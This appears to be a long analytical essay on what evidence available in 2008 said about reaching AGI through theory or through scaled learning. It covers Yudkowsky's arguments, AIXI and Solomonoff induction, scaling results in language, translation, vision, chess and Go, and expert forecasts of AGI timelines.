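Engineers understand backpropagation well, including why small steps down the slope reduce the error, but they don't understand the program that the trained weights implement. Yudkowsky's argument tends to conflate these two kinds of understanding, and one of his own examples shows the difference. In a post of 17 November 2008 on the rivalry between logic and neural networks, he reported meeting someone who thought Google's translator was a triumph of mystery, because its team had built an Arabic translator from a huge body of text though no one on the team spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky answered that the team used well-understood statistical methods, and that its ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than the Deep Blue programmers' weakness at chess.

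He was right, but the answer undermines much of his premise. If people who know how to extract regularities from text can build a translator without knowing Arabic, perhaps people who know how to build a good learner can build a reasoning machine without knowing how reasoning works. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a 2012 reposting, made the general point that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people do not understand and that outperform other methods. That was already true in 2008. Jed Harris, commenting on the original post, said that serious researchers had abandoned the plans on Yudkowsky's list and moved on to statistical learning. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He praised the field because its members can often state what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits, and said that his real targets were the AGI projects of the day,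 where people still believed in mysterious algorithms.

He could still have asked why anyone should expect a learning procedure to find general intelligence, and theorists of the time had little answer. The standard theory measures a class of models by its VC dimension, h, the largest number of examples the class can fit under every possible labeling. With n training examples, the gap between a model's error on those examples and its error on new ones is at most about √(h/n), ignoring smaller factors. For a network, h grows with the number of weights. Once h exceeds n, the formula guarantees nothing, and many researchers took this as a reason to keep models small.

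An early commenter on *Artificial Addition* noticed that the brain seems to break this rule. By the figures Bostrom used, a brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ connections, or some 800,000 for every second of the first twenty years of life. Yet people generalise well from what they have seen. The human genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, too few to specify each connection individually. So either the brain somehow limits its own flexibility, or the formula understates how well learners of this kind generalise. In both cases, a forecaster could not reasonably treat the theory as proof that very large networks would fail, though she also had no proof that they would succeed.

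The history of backpropagation partly supports both sides. Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights, in 1957. It cannot even learn to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding layers would help, but nobody knew how to train them until someone applied the calculus described above, in 1974 by Yudkowsky's dating. He wrote that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed the step took a couple of hours, or three days at most. Computers became much faster during those seventeen years, but the missing idea did not come from faster hardware. However, the idea was a small piece of mathematics about how to adjust weights, and it did not explain what intelligence is.

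### Whether there was an insight to find

The fable in *Artificial Addition* is persuasive because readers already know that addition has a short, exact rule, so training a machine to add without looking for that rule seems perverse. The fable assumes that intelligence has something comparable, which was the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky's positive argument came from the history of science. Stars, chemistry and life all looked impenetrable until scientists explained them, and then a great deal became easy. Hanson, who thought that minds needed thousands of small insights, answered that anyone relying on powerful new insights has to ask how often they come and how many the job requires. He found the record in AI discouraging. Yudkowsky wanted to separate whether compact insights exist from how fast people could find them. The distinction is fair, but a bet on principled AGI requires both that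 such insights exist and that people can find them fast enough.

The examples from science also support the bet less than they seem to. Darwin explained why organisms are well adapted, but his theory did not show biologists how to design one. Physicists know the equations of the atmosphere, but weather forecasters still need enormous computers. A field can have a deep and correct theory and still have to solve its practical problems through detail and calculation. AI researchers had raised similar doubts well before 2008. Patrick Winston, introducing *Logical vs. Analogical* (Minsky, 1990), remarked that a scientific education conditions people to expect a simple, compact explanation for everything, including intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, sided with neither the logicians nor the enthusiasts for networks. Even Yudkowsky, in 2002, had described general intelligence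 as a complex system of many specialised, interdependent processes, which is very different from one elegant rule.

A working invention can also come before a correct theory of it. The Montgolfier brothers flew hot-air balloons in 1783 while believing that smoke lifted them. They had watched light things rise over fires, and they built and tested until something worked. A reader of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* expected AI to develop similarly, with the insight coming only to a researcher who had 10,000 failed programs on his hard drive. If so, experimenters were more likely than theorists to reach AGI first, even if the final design rested on a genuine theory.

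### What Yudkowsky predicted about neural networks

In 2023, readers were still arguing about whether these posts had predicted that neural networks would fail. Some thought they plainly had. Yudkowsky had mocked people's hopes for networks, said they had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, and told a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons". He had also written that it is hard to build a flying machine without a concept of lift, which is a claim about ability, not safety.

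Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was attacking bad reasons for optimism. He wrote that he didn't think the thirty years of failure justified any conclusion. He acknowledged that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems and had deeper mathematics than the logical approach. He admired a running robot controlled by a network of about twenty artificial neurons, though its builders had given each neuron its own equation and knew exactly how the whole thing worked. When an enthusiast told him that networks solve problems without anyone knowing how, he didn't deny that they solve problems, but said that not knowing how was bad.

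Both sides can quote Yudkowsky, but two comparisons narrow the possibilities. He said that the traditional kind of logical AI would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon, and he made no such forecast about neural networks. However, when he conceded that two of the five plans would eventually work, he left out the one that ran neural networks on a brain-sized computer. The natural reading is that he thought networks were unlikely to lead to AGI without deeper understanding, but did not rule them out. Some readers have suggested that he privately expected more from them and kept quiet for safety reasons, but nothing he published at the time supports this.

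### Solomonoff induction

*Failure By Analogy* challenges believers in computing power to define intelligence without pointing to a human. A small group of theorists had already done so. They started from the problem of predicting the next symbol in a string, which Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, solved in the 1960s.

Solomonoff's answer was to consider every possible computer program that could have produced the string so far, and to trust short programs more than long ones. Writing ℓ(p) for the length of program p in bits, the weight of a string x is

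M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, which turns Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into a calculation. If x is the string so far, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the weight of x followed by a 1, divided by the weight of x. Suppose x is 0101010101. A very short program prints 01 forever. A program that prints the same ten digits and then breaks the pattern needs extra instructions for where to break it. If those take ten more bits, its weight is about a thousandth of the shorter program's.

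Solomonoff also proved that the method works if the symbols come from a rule that a computer could follow, possibly one involving chance. If the shortest program for this rule has K bits, the expected sum of the squared differences between Solomonoff's probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.35 × K, even over an endless string. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 350, so the errors must eventually fade away. The predictor needs no prior knowledge of the subject.

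### AIXI and the measurement of intelligence

Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, extended this from prediction to action around 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. It treats the environment as an unknown program and weights the candidates as Solomonoff did. It then picks the action a with the highest value of

sum over possible responses e of P(e | history, a) × [reward in e + best expected reward afterwards].

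P is the probability that the weighted programs together assign to a response. AIXI computes the last term by applying the same formula to every later step, up to a fixed horizon. In effect, it predicts what each plan would lead to and follows the best one.

Legg and Hutter turned the idea into a measure of intelligence in 2007, and it is at the centre of Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. For an agent π, they defined

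Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment. Intelligence in this sense is the ability to do well in many environments, with simple ones counting for more. A chess program gets some reward in environments that amount to chess and almost none elsewhere, so its score is tiny. An ideal agent like AIXI has the highest possible score.

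For someone hoping for principled AGI, this was the most encouraging result of the period. Researchers could define general intelligence in a line or two and prove theorems about it. The definition doesn't mention people or neurons, and it explains why an agent of this design would succeed, roughly as lift explains flight. This made it hard to argue that intelligence is too messy for theory.

But nobody can build AIXI. Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all, so no computer can calculate the weights exactly. Hutter described a restricted version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2^l steps for every action. If l is 1,000, which is very short for a program, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. The theory specifies what an ideal agent would do but doesn't explain how a machine with limited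 computing power could approximate it.

General methods help with that gap. These are search and learning procedures that improve with more computing and need little built-in knowledge of the task. AIXI itself uses learning to predict and search to choose actions. Any program that learns to assign probabilities to the next symbol roughly approximates Solomonoff's formula for ideal prediction. Hutter put this idea into practice in 2006 by offering a prize for compressing 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Compression measures prediction because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. In this theory, more computing power lets an agent test more and longer hypotheses and look further ahead, which answers Yudkowsky's question about why computing power should have anything to do with intelligence.

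Supporters of the compute-driven view could not conclude too much from these theorems either, because the theorems cover a search through all programs. Training a neural network step by step explores only a small part of that space, and no theorem guaranteed that this part contained an intelligent program or that training would find one.

Legg also proved in 2006 that no short program can be a universal learner, which should have worried anyone who wanted simple designs with proofs attached. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Legg showed further that, beyond some level of complexity, no fixed set of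 axioms is enough to prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. These are worst-case results, and a simple learner might still do very well in the actual world, where sequences are not designed to defeat it. Even so, they undermined the hope of shrinking AIXI into something both compact and universal. By 2009, Legg was looking to neuroscience and machine learning for working algorithms.

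An ideal forecaster with only these arguments could have dismissed both extreme positions. Evolution shows that AGI does not require a theory, and seventeen years without backpropagation show that computing power doesn't automatically produce the ideas needed to use it. Between the extremes, the arguments modestly favour trained systems, which require some understanding of how to learn rather than a complete understanding of how to think, because a learner can acquire knowledge that its builders lack. The forecaster could still have given principled AGI a substantial chance, but with far less confidence than *Artificial Addition* expressed. To go further, she would have needed experiments to show whether learning procedures kept finding better programs as people gave them more data and computing power.

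## Evidence from experiments and large AI projects

The most direct experiments on whether learning procedures improve with scale came from language research, because text was cheap. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes an attempt to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Banko and Brill first tried giving the existing learning algorithms more text, because looking for a better algorithm or adding more sophisticated clues would have been expensive.

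### A billion words of text

Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the examples. Most researchers in the field used a million words of training text or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion and trained four simple learners on larger and larger portions, then tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* held out of the training text. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, each tenfold increase in training text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

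In one comparison, accuracy in choosing "among" or "between" rose from 81.8% with a million words of training text to 90.2% with a billion. For "then" or "than", it rose from 96.2% to 98.8%. Using a thousand times as much text removed nearly half the errors in the first case and about two thirds in the second.

Banko and Brill also tested a popular refinement in which several learners vote on the answer. Voting beat the best single learner when the training text was small, added little beyond a million words, and lowered accuracy on the largest training sets. They proposed that researchers build bigger training sets and focus less on comparing methods on small ones.

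They cautioned that the result might not extend to other tasks, since few come with correct answers already supplied. When they started the learners on a million correctly labelled words and let them label the rest of the text themselves, accuracy on "then" and "than" peaked at 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell slightly below its starting level with 500 million.

### Translation by counting

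Machine translation gave a more impressive example. To translate a French sentence f into English, a statistical translator looks for the English sentence e that maximizes P(e) × P(f | e). Estimating P(f | e), the probability that f would be the translation of e, requires texts that exist in both languages. But a program can estimate P(e), the probability that someone would write e, from English text alone, so it can use the Web.

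The usual way to estimate P(e) was to count short sequences of words, called n-grams. If "red" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "red wheelbarrow" five times, the program gives "wheelbarrow" a probability of 0.005 after "red". The program also needs a way to score sequences that never occurred in the text. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) at Google used a crude rule they named Stupid Backoff. When a sequence is missing, the rule drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence, and multiplies its score by a constant. They trained on up to two trillion words and punctuation marks and stored up to 300 billion sequences. As the amount of text grew, the rule came close to the quality of the best standard method.

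Researchers outside Google could work with similar data. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) note in a patent application with the same title that Google had contributed n-gram counts from about a trillion words of Web text to a public archive for language researchers.

The field had seen the main result two years earlier. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 workshop talk by Franz Och, who led the work at Google, based on one co-author's memory of attending it. Och showed a bar chart on which translation quality rose each time he doubled the training text. Academics in the audience worried that their grant applications and dissertations had become pointless. Other groups found the same pattern. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), which cites measurements from 2008, gives the rule that each doubling raises the score by a fixed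 amount, both for translated pairs and for text in one language.

In a public test the same year, NIST (2005), the US standards institute, had Google's system and others translate 100 Arabic news articles. It scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Google scored 0.513, and the runner-up, a university institute that also used statistical methods, scored 0.466. Systran, a commercial company whose software relied on handwritten rules, scored 0.108. Google's own public service still used Systran's software, according to Fortnightly Mailing (2006), a British blog. Och (2005), in *The machines do the translating*, contrasted Google's learned models with such rules and credited the company's computers, which let his team run many experiments on huge data sets.

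Google's lead over Systran is strong evidence for learning over handwritten rules, even if BLEU exaggerates it. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that BLEU could badly underrate a rule-based system that human judges liked. The test is much weaker evidence that Google won because it had more text, since all entrants in the main contest had to use the same pool of data. NIST also ran a contest that allowed any public data. There Google scored 0.514 on Arabic, practically the same as in the main contest, and did very slightly worse on Chinese. Its lead over the other statistical systems must have come largely from something else, such as better methods or more experiments.

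Built-in knowledge of language still helped. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* reports that using models of grammar together with n-grams from up to a trillion words of Web text raised BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by up to 1.6 points out of 100. The tests used data from 2006 and 2007.

Counting word sequences is limited because almost all possible sentences are new. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, and two trillion words of text can contain at most 2 × 10¹² of them. A neural network can get around this limit by representing each word as a list of numbers, so what it learns about "Tuesday" carries over to "Wednesday". Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, used such networks to choose among candidate translations and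 gained more than two BLEU points over a strong system. This was public evidence that neural networks could improve on counting in a serious language system, though few people outside translation research noticed.

### Deep belief networks

Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto was working on a different obstacle, how to train networks with many layers. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained a network one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the images. Each later layer learned to model the outputs of the layer below it, and the top layer also received the labels. A slower procedure then adjusted all the layers together.

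Hinton and colleagues had to solve the problem in Yudkowsky's burglar-alarm example, where learning of one possible cause makes another less likely. In a network with thousands of possible hidden causes, the probability of each one depends on all the others, and calculating them takes far too long. They found a mathematical condition under which these dependencies cancel out, and derived their layer-by-layer method from it. So the best-known neural-network result of the decade came out of theoretical work on belief networks, the field Pearl founded.

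They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network had about 1.7 million weights and took about a week to train. It misread 1.25% of the test images. A support vector machine, a method derived from the theory of VC dimension, misread 1.4%, and the best ordinary networks trained by backpropagation misread about 1.5%. None of these programs had built-in knowledge of images, so they would have scored the same if someone had shuffled the pixels in every image in the same way.

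A lead of 15 images over the support vector machine could easily be luck, since the network's error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31% when Hinton and colleagues trained it for another six weeks. Programs with built-in knowledge of images did clearly better than their network. A network whose wiring was based on the assumption that the same stroke can appear anywhere in a picture had an error rate of 0.95%, and a hand-coded program for matching shapes reached 0.63%. The best result in their comparison, 0.4%, came from a network with this wiring that had also trained on artificially distorted copies of the digits. A reader in 2006 who looked only at the scores would have concluded that learning works best with some knowledge built in.

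More importantly, the paper gave a partial answer to the theorists who expected large networks to fail. A label that names one of ten digits carries only 3.3 bits of information, so 60,000 labels carry about 200,000 bits, far too few to determine 1.7 million weights. An image has 784 pixels and can carry hundreds of bits, so a network that learns to model the images has much more to learn from and can have many more weights without just memorising its examples.

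Hinton and colleagues noted that their network had about as many adjustable numbers as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and they thought that matching human vision might take much bigger networks. A human brain has about 300 million times as many connections as their network had adjustable numbers. But they reported a result for only one network size, and nobody had plotted how errors changed as such networks grew.

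### What nobody had measured

In 2008 there was no graph of performance on a wide range of tasks against computing power, which one would want for forecasting AGI from experiments. Banko and Brill and the translation researchers had varied the amount of text, not computing power, and each group had measured performance on a single task. Processing more text usually takes more computing, but the researchers did not report what a given amount of computing could achieve if someone used it well. Nobody had used Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence to rate real programs.

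But the curves were also discouraging, because errors on "among" and "between" fell by only about 2.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in text. If that continued, eliminating the errors for this one pair of words would take around three trillion words of text. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, so the learners were getting much less out of their text than a brain does. Yudkowsky could reasonably attribute this to a missing idea, but it was just as reasonable for Moravec to say that the learners were minute compared with a brain and that nobody knew how one of the right size would behave.

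### Chess and Go

Computer chess came closest to supplying the missing graph. A chess program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking one half-move further could take 35 times as much computing. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At best, this reduces the factor from 35 to its square root, about six.

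In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths. Searching one half-move deeper added about 200 rating points, enough to score 75% against the shallower version, although the gain shrank at greater depths. Each extra half-move took about six times as much computing power, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth nearly 80 rating points. Some people extrapolated this trend towards the world champion's rating.

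In 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, using 480 special-purpose chips to examine about 200 million positions per second. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 the year before. Between the matches, IBM's team made the machine about twice as fast and worked with grandmasters on the handmade formula that scored positions, which took some 8,000 features into account. The matches show that search can replace a great deal of human judgement in chess, but not how much speed alone contributed. Deep Blue was no better at anything else, so the steepest measured gains from computing power gave no evidence about generality.

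Go was harder because a position has about 250 possible moves and nobody could write a good formula for scoring one. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go researcher and strong amateur, gave one of the leading programs 29 extra stones at the start and still won. Faster computers had improved these programs little, since they relied heavily on handwritten knowledge.

Then in 2006 several researchers developed Monte Carlo tree search. A program that uses it plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts who wins. To decide which move to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

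w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of games it has tried with that move, w the number of those it won, N the total number of games and c a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that it has hardly tried. With more computing the program plays more games and its estimates improve.

On 7 August 2008, MoGo, a program by a French team, used this method to beat the professional Kim Myungwan by a point and a half. Kim had given it nine stones, the largest customary handicap. MoGo ran on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer, with a combined peak speed of about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per second. That is about a seventh of Moravec's estimate for the human brain, and MoGo still needed the handicap, so the match did not show that raw hardware was enough. But Go programs had improved more in two years than in the previous ten, because somebody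 had found a general method that could make use of the hardware. The method was an insight about how to search, and its inventors learned very little from it about how good players think.

### Strategic Computing and Cyc

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, spent about a billion dollars on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993 through its Strategic Computing programme. It wanted a driverless vehicle for the army, an automatic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy, and it funded new parallel computers to run them. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a test road near Denver at about the speed of a cyclist. The programme produced useful computers and better speech recognition, but it came nowhere near general intelligence, and DARPA moved its money to high-performance computing.

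That suggests a big budget and fast machines are not enough. It is weaker evidence against learning from data, because the planners relied mostly on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. The most powerful computers the programme paid for in the 1980s also ran at least a thousand times slower than Moravec's estimate for the brain.

Cyc was a bet on accumulating a large amount of knowledge. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 because he thought programs failed for lack of common sense, which consists of millions of facts that nobody bothers to write down. His staff typed these facts in using formal logic. He expected Cyc would eventually know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

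Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), quotes a history of Cyc that gives later totals of 30 million statements and 2,000 person-years. In that history, the number of statements doubles every six years and reaches 100 million in 2032, which implies about six million in 2008. That was more than twenty times Lenat's first estimate, yet in 2008 Cyc still could not learn from text without help.

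Lenat's forecast has the same form as one based on hardware. He picked a quantity he could count, estimated how much of it a mind needs, and expected general ability to appear at that level. It didn't, so a forecaster had reason to distrust thresholds, including Moravec's. But Cyc's staff had no curve connecting their number of statements to performance, and never measured anything like the steady gains of Banko and Brill's learners.

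### The record of theory-led projects

Pearl's Bayesian networks, the graphical models behind Yudkowsky's favourite example, were the strongest case for theory over scale. *Between the Booms*, a history of AI after the 1980s in Communications of the ACM, describes how researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted probabilistic methods within a few years of Pearl's 1988 book. The theory worked, but it did not lead to general intelligence. Pearl's approach required human experts to define how the causes and effects in a model were connected, and exact calculation becomes impractically slow in large, densely connected networks.

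The support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed, was another success for theory, since it nearly matched Hinton's network on handwritten digits. But the theory was about learning, and the method's users understood no more than Hinton did about how people recognise digits.

Projects that started from a theory of intelligence had a worse record. John McCarthy began trying to express common sense in formal logic in the late 1950s. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent about $400 million over a decade on parallel computers for logic programs and did not produce the reasoning machines it had promised. Hutter's AIXI was a better-defined theory than either, but nobody had built more than toy versions. Yudkowsky's own 2002 design never became a working program.

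Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the logicians had the wrong theory, and that the Institute had a handful of staff while DARPA had a billion dollars. A few people failing to build AGI in eight years is hardly evidence of anything. But fifty years of work by many of the best people in AI suggests that a theory of thinking was at least very hard to find. Theorists of learning and search made more progress, and their results became more useful as computers got faster.

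### Why small experiments favour built-in knowledge

The published comparisons of methods had a bias that a careful reader could have spotted. Suppose a program with a lot of built-in knowledge scores 60 on some test and gains one point each time its computing power doubles. A general method starts at 40 and gains three points per doubling. If a program's score is a + b × log₂C, where C is computing power, the two methods draw level when

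log₂C = (60 − 40) / (3 − 1) = 10.

Closing the 20-point gap takes about a thousand times the original computing power, which a researcher on a fixed budget gets after fifteen years if speed doubles every 18 months. Someone who works on the general method for five years will see the gap shrink to 13 points and will lose every comparison along the way. Because reviewers and funders look at those comparisons, many researchers will give up on the general method. With fewer people improving it, it will look weaker still. The published record will consist largely of clever methods that won with the computing power researchers could afford.

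In the 1970s most speech recognition researchers thought that a program would have to understand a sentence to transcribe it. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead trained a statistical model to guess each word from the ones before it. Much of the training text came from 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust case. According to Communications of the ACM, the group had a reliable system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words by 1984, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence, so the system was impossible to sell and difficult even to demonstrate. By the end of the 1990s, personal computers were transcribing continuous speech with the same basic approach. Richard Sutton later based his essay "The Bitter Lesson" partly on this history and that of chess.

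In 1993, Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that chose moves by playing random games to the end. It was weak, and most Go programmers kept writing rules. MoGo's method builds on the same idea, but it has a much better way to choose which moves to explore and uses far more computing power.

In all of these cases the general method eventually did well, but most methods that look weak at small scale remain weak at larger scale. Communications of the ACM also describes the enthusiasm in the early 1990s for genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by mixing and selecting them, and for artificial life, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Both were general and could use any amount of computing power, but neither had led to anything like general intelligence by 2008.

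Suppose that 90% of the methods that would eventually succeed at large scale look poor in small experiments, and so do 99% of the methods that never would. A poor result should then multiply the odds of eventual success by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which barely changes them. So the long disappointment with neural networks was weak evidence against them. It was not evidence in their favour, and a forecaster still had to estimate how likely they were to succeed before taking those results into account.

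It was better to judge any method by how fast it improved with scale. Banko and Brill had published that advice in 2001, and by 2008 there were measured gains from scale in chess, word choice and translation. Anyone who had judged trained systems by their standing in small comparisons should therefore have raised their estimate of those systems' chances.

The measured gains came from different methods on different narrow tasks, and a forecaster could not have used any of them to estimate how much computing a network would need before it could reason or plan. The choice of examples also involves some hindsight. People who know what happened later can pick Banko and Brill out of thousands of papers, most of which compared methods on small data sets, and Gwern Branwen has argued that the surprise was hard to avoid. Och's talk is the best exception, because the people in the room saw at once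 that it mattered, though they were alarmed about the future of translation research.

A well-funded laboratory could have gone further in 2008 by training neural networks of several sizes on the same large body of text, testing each on many tasks and plotting the results against computing power. Nobody ran this experiment, which would have taken months on an expensive machine to test a method that was still marginal in AI.

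## Evidence from expert opinion and past forecasts

Without such an experiment, a forecaster in 2008 could still ask what people who knew the field expected. Several people had run surveys, and the answers depended heavily on whom they asked. The last survey in the table dates from March 2009, three months after the cut-off, but its respondents had almost certainly formed their views earlier.

| Year | Who answered | What the question was about | Answer |
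|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near AI | Intelligence at adult human level | Most common answer: more than 50 years |
| 2005 | People at three conferences on converging technologies | Hardware and knowledge to build the equivalent of a brain | Median 2085 |
| 2006 | People at the Dartmouth anniversary conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
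| 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Mostly within about 50 years |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing as human in conversation | Median 2040 for even odds |

### The Dartmouth anniversary poll

In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that launched AI as a field. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* describes an informal poll of the participants. In it, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never", which left only 18% for anything sooner.

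Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, described the respondents as handpicked academic AI researchers. But Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, wrote in a 2013 essay for MIRI that many were college students attending the conference. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI forecasts, could not find out how many people answered. Muehlhauser also suspected that some respondents took "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. If so, they may have answered "never" for philosophical reasons while believing that a machine could do any job.

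The speakers at Dartmouth all knew the history of AI, and most had contributed to the field, but they disagreed just as widely. McCarthy thought human-level AI by 2056 was likely but not assured. Oliver Selfridge, who had also attended the 1956 workshop, did not expect it by then, while Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Kurzweil was confident that a machine would pass as human within 25 years, but many in the audience disagreed.

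### Neuroscientists and engineers in 2008

In June 2008, the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue, *The Singularity* (2008), to the singularity, a loose name for Good's intelligence explosion and its consequences. Most contributors were sceptical, but Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea, expected the singularity by 2030. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought engineers would build AGI one day because people are themselves machines. Among the sceptics, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) called the whole story wrong in *Singular Simplicity*, and the science journalist John Horgan collected the doubts of prominent neuroscientists.

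Wolf Singer told Horgan that an imminent singularity was science fiction. Christof Koch was also sceptical and said there might be no universal principle behind how neurons process information. Steven Rose suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below individual neurons, so its computing power could be many orders of magnitude higher than the usual estimates. Gerald Rubin, who directed a project to map the fruit fly's brain, expected the work to take 20 years and bring scientists a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind.

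The editors had asked for articles on consciousness, and much of Horgan's essay concerned copying people's minds into computers. A scientist can think that conscious machines and mind copying are both far off and still expect a machine that does most human work. The neuroscientists knew how little anyone understood about the brain, so their testimony was strong evidence against Kurzweil's expectation that brain scans would soon reveal the necessary methods. But they had no special knowledge of whether engineers could build such a machine in another way. Even Rose's objection weakens the hardware forecasts less than it seems to, because raising the estimate of the brain's computing power a thousandfold delays the predicted date by only about 15 years.

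The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more general doubt in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*. He had no argument that AGI was impossible, but he thought the lack of such an argument meant less the further ahead one looked. He asked for any pre-1950 forecast of the twenty-first century that did not now seem mostly quaint. In a 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky said it was fairly obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades. Aaronson replied that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable to him.

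### The AGI conference of 2009

Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others led research at small organisations or worked for companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass as human in conversation by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. When respondents assumed an extra $100 billion in funding, these dates moved by only a few years. They disagreed about whether a machine would first pass as human, handle third-grade schoolwork or do science worthy of a Nobel Prize.

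The sample leans towards early dates because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely attend conferences about building it. Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their results broadly agreed with the 2006 poll, and that many informed people expected AGI around the middle of the century. The 2006 poll does not seem to support this, since 82% of its respondents answered "more than 50 years" or "never".

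The field was also hard to sample. In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew never mentioned AGI in their papers, because they feared colleagues would label them cranks. A forecaster who relied on published opinion would therefore hear from committed enthusiasts and sceptics, but very little from people in between.

### The record of AI forecasts

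People had been forecasting AGI since 1950, and by 2008 some of their dates had passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated forecasts collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Some were made after 2008, but anyone could have collected the older ones by then. When Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, the years often differed by fifty, so many forecasts had to be badly wrong. About a third put AGI between 16 and 25 years away, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

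Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AGI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 forecasters, and only 12 of these had picked a date within five years of their expected death, so the joke doesn't describe most of them.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and laypeople make the same forecasts, came from misreading a column in their spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) discovered in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and it put Moravec, Kurzweil and Good in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the same data by occupation, 54% of AGI researchers' forecasts fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and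 13% for everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse.

These forecasters were not a fair sample either. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who make public statements about AGI give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A forecaster in 2008 would have had forecasts from only the first two groups.

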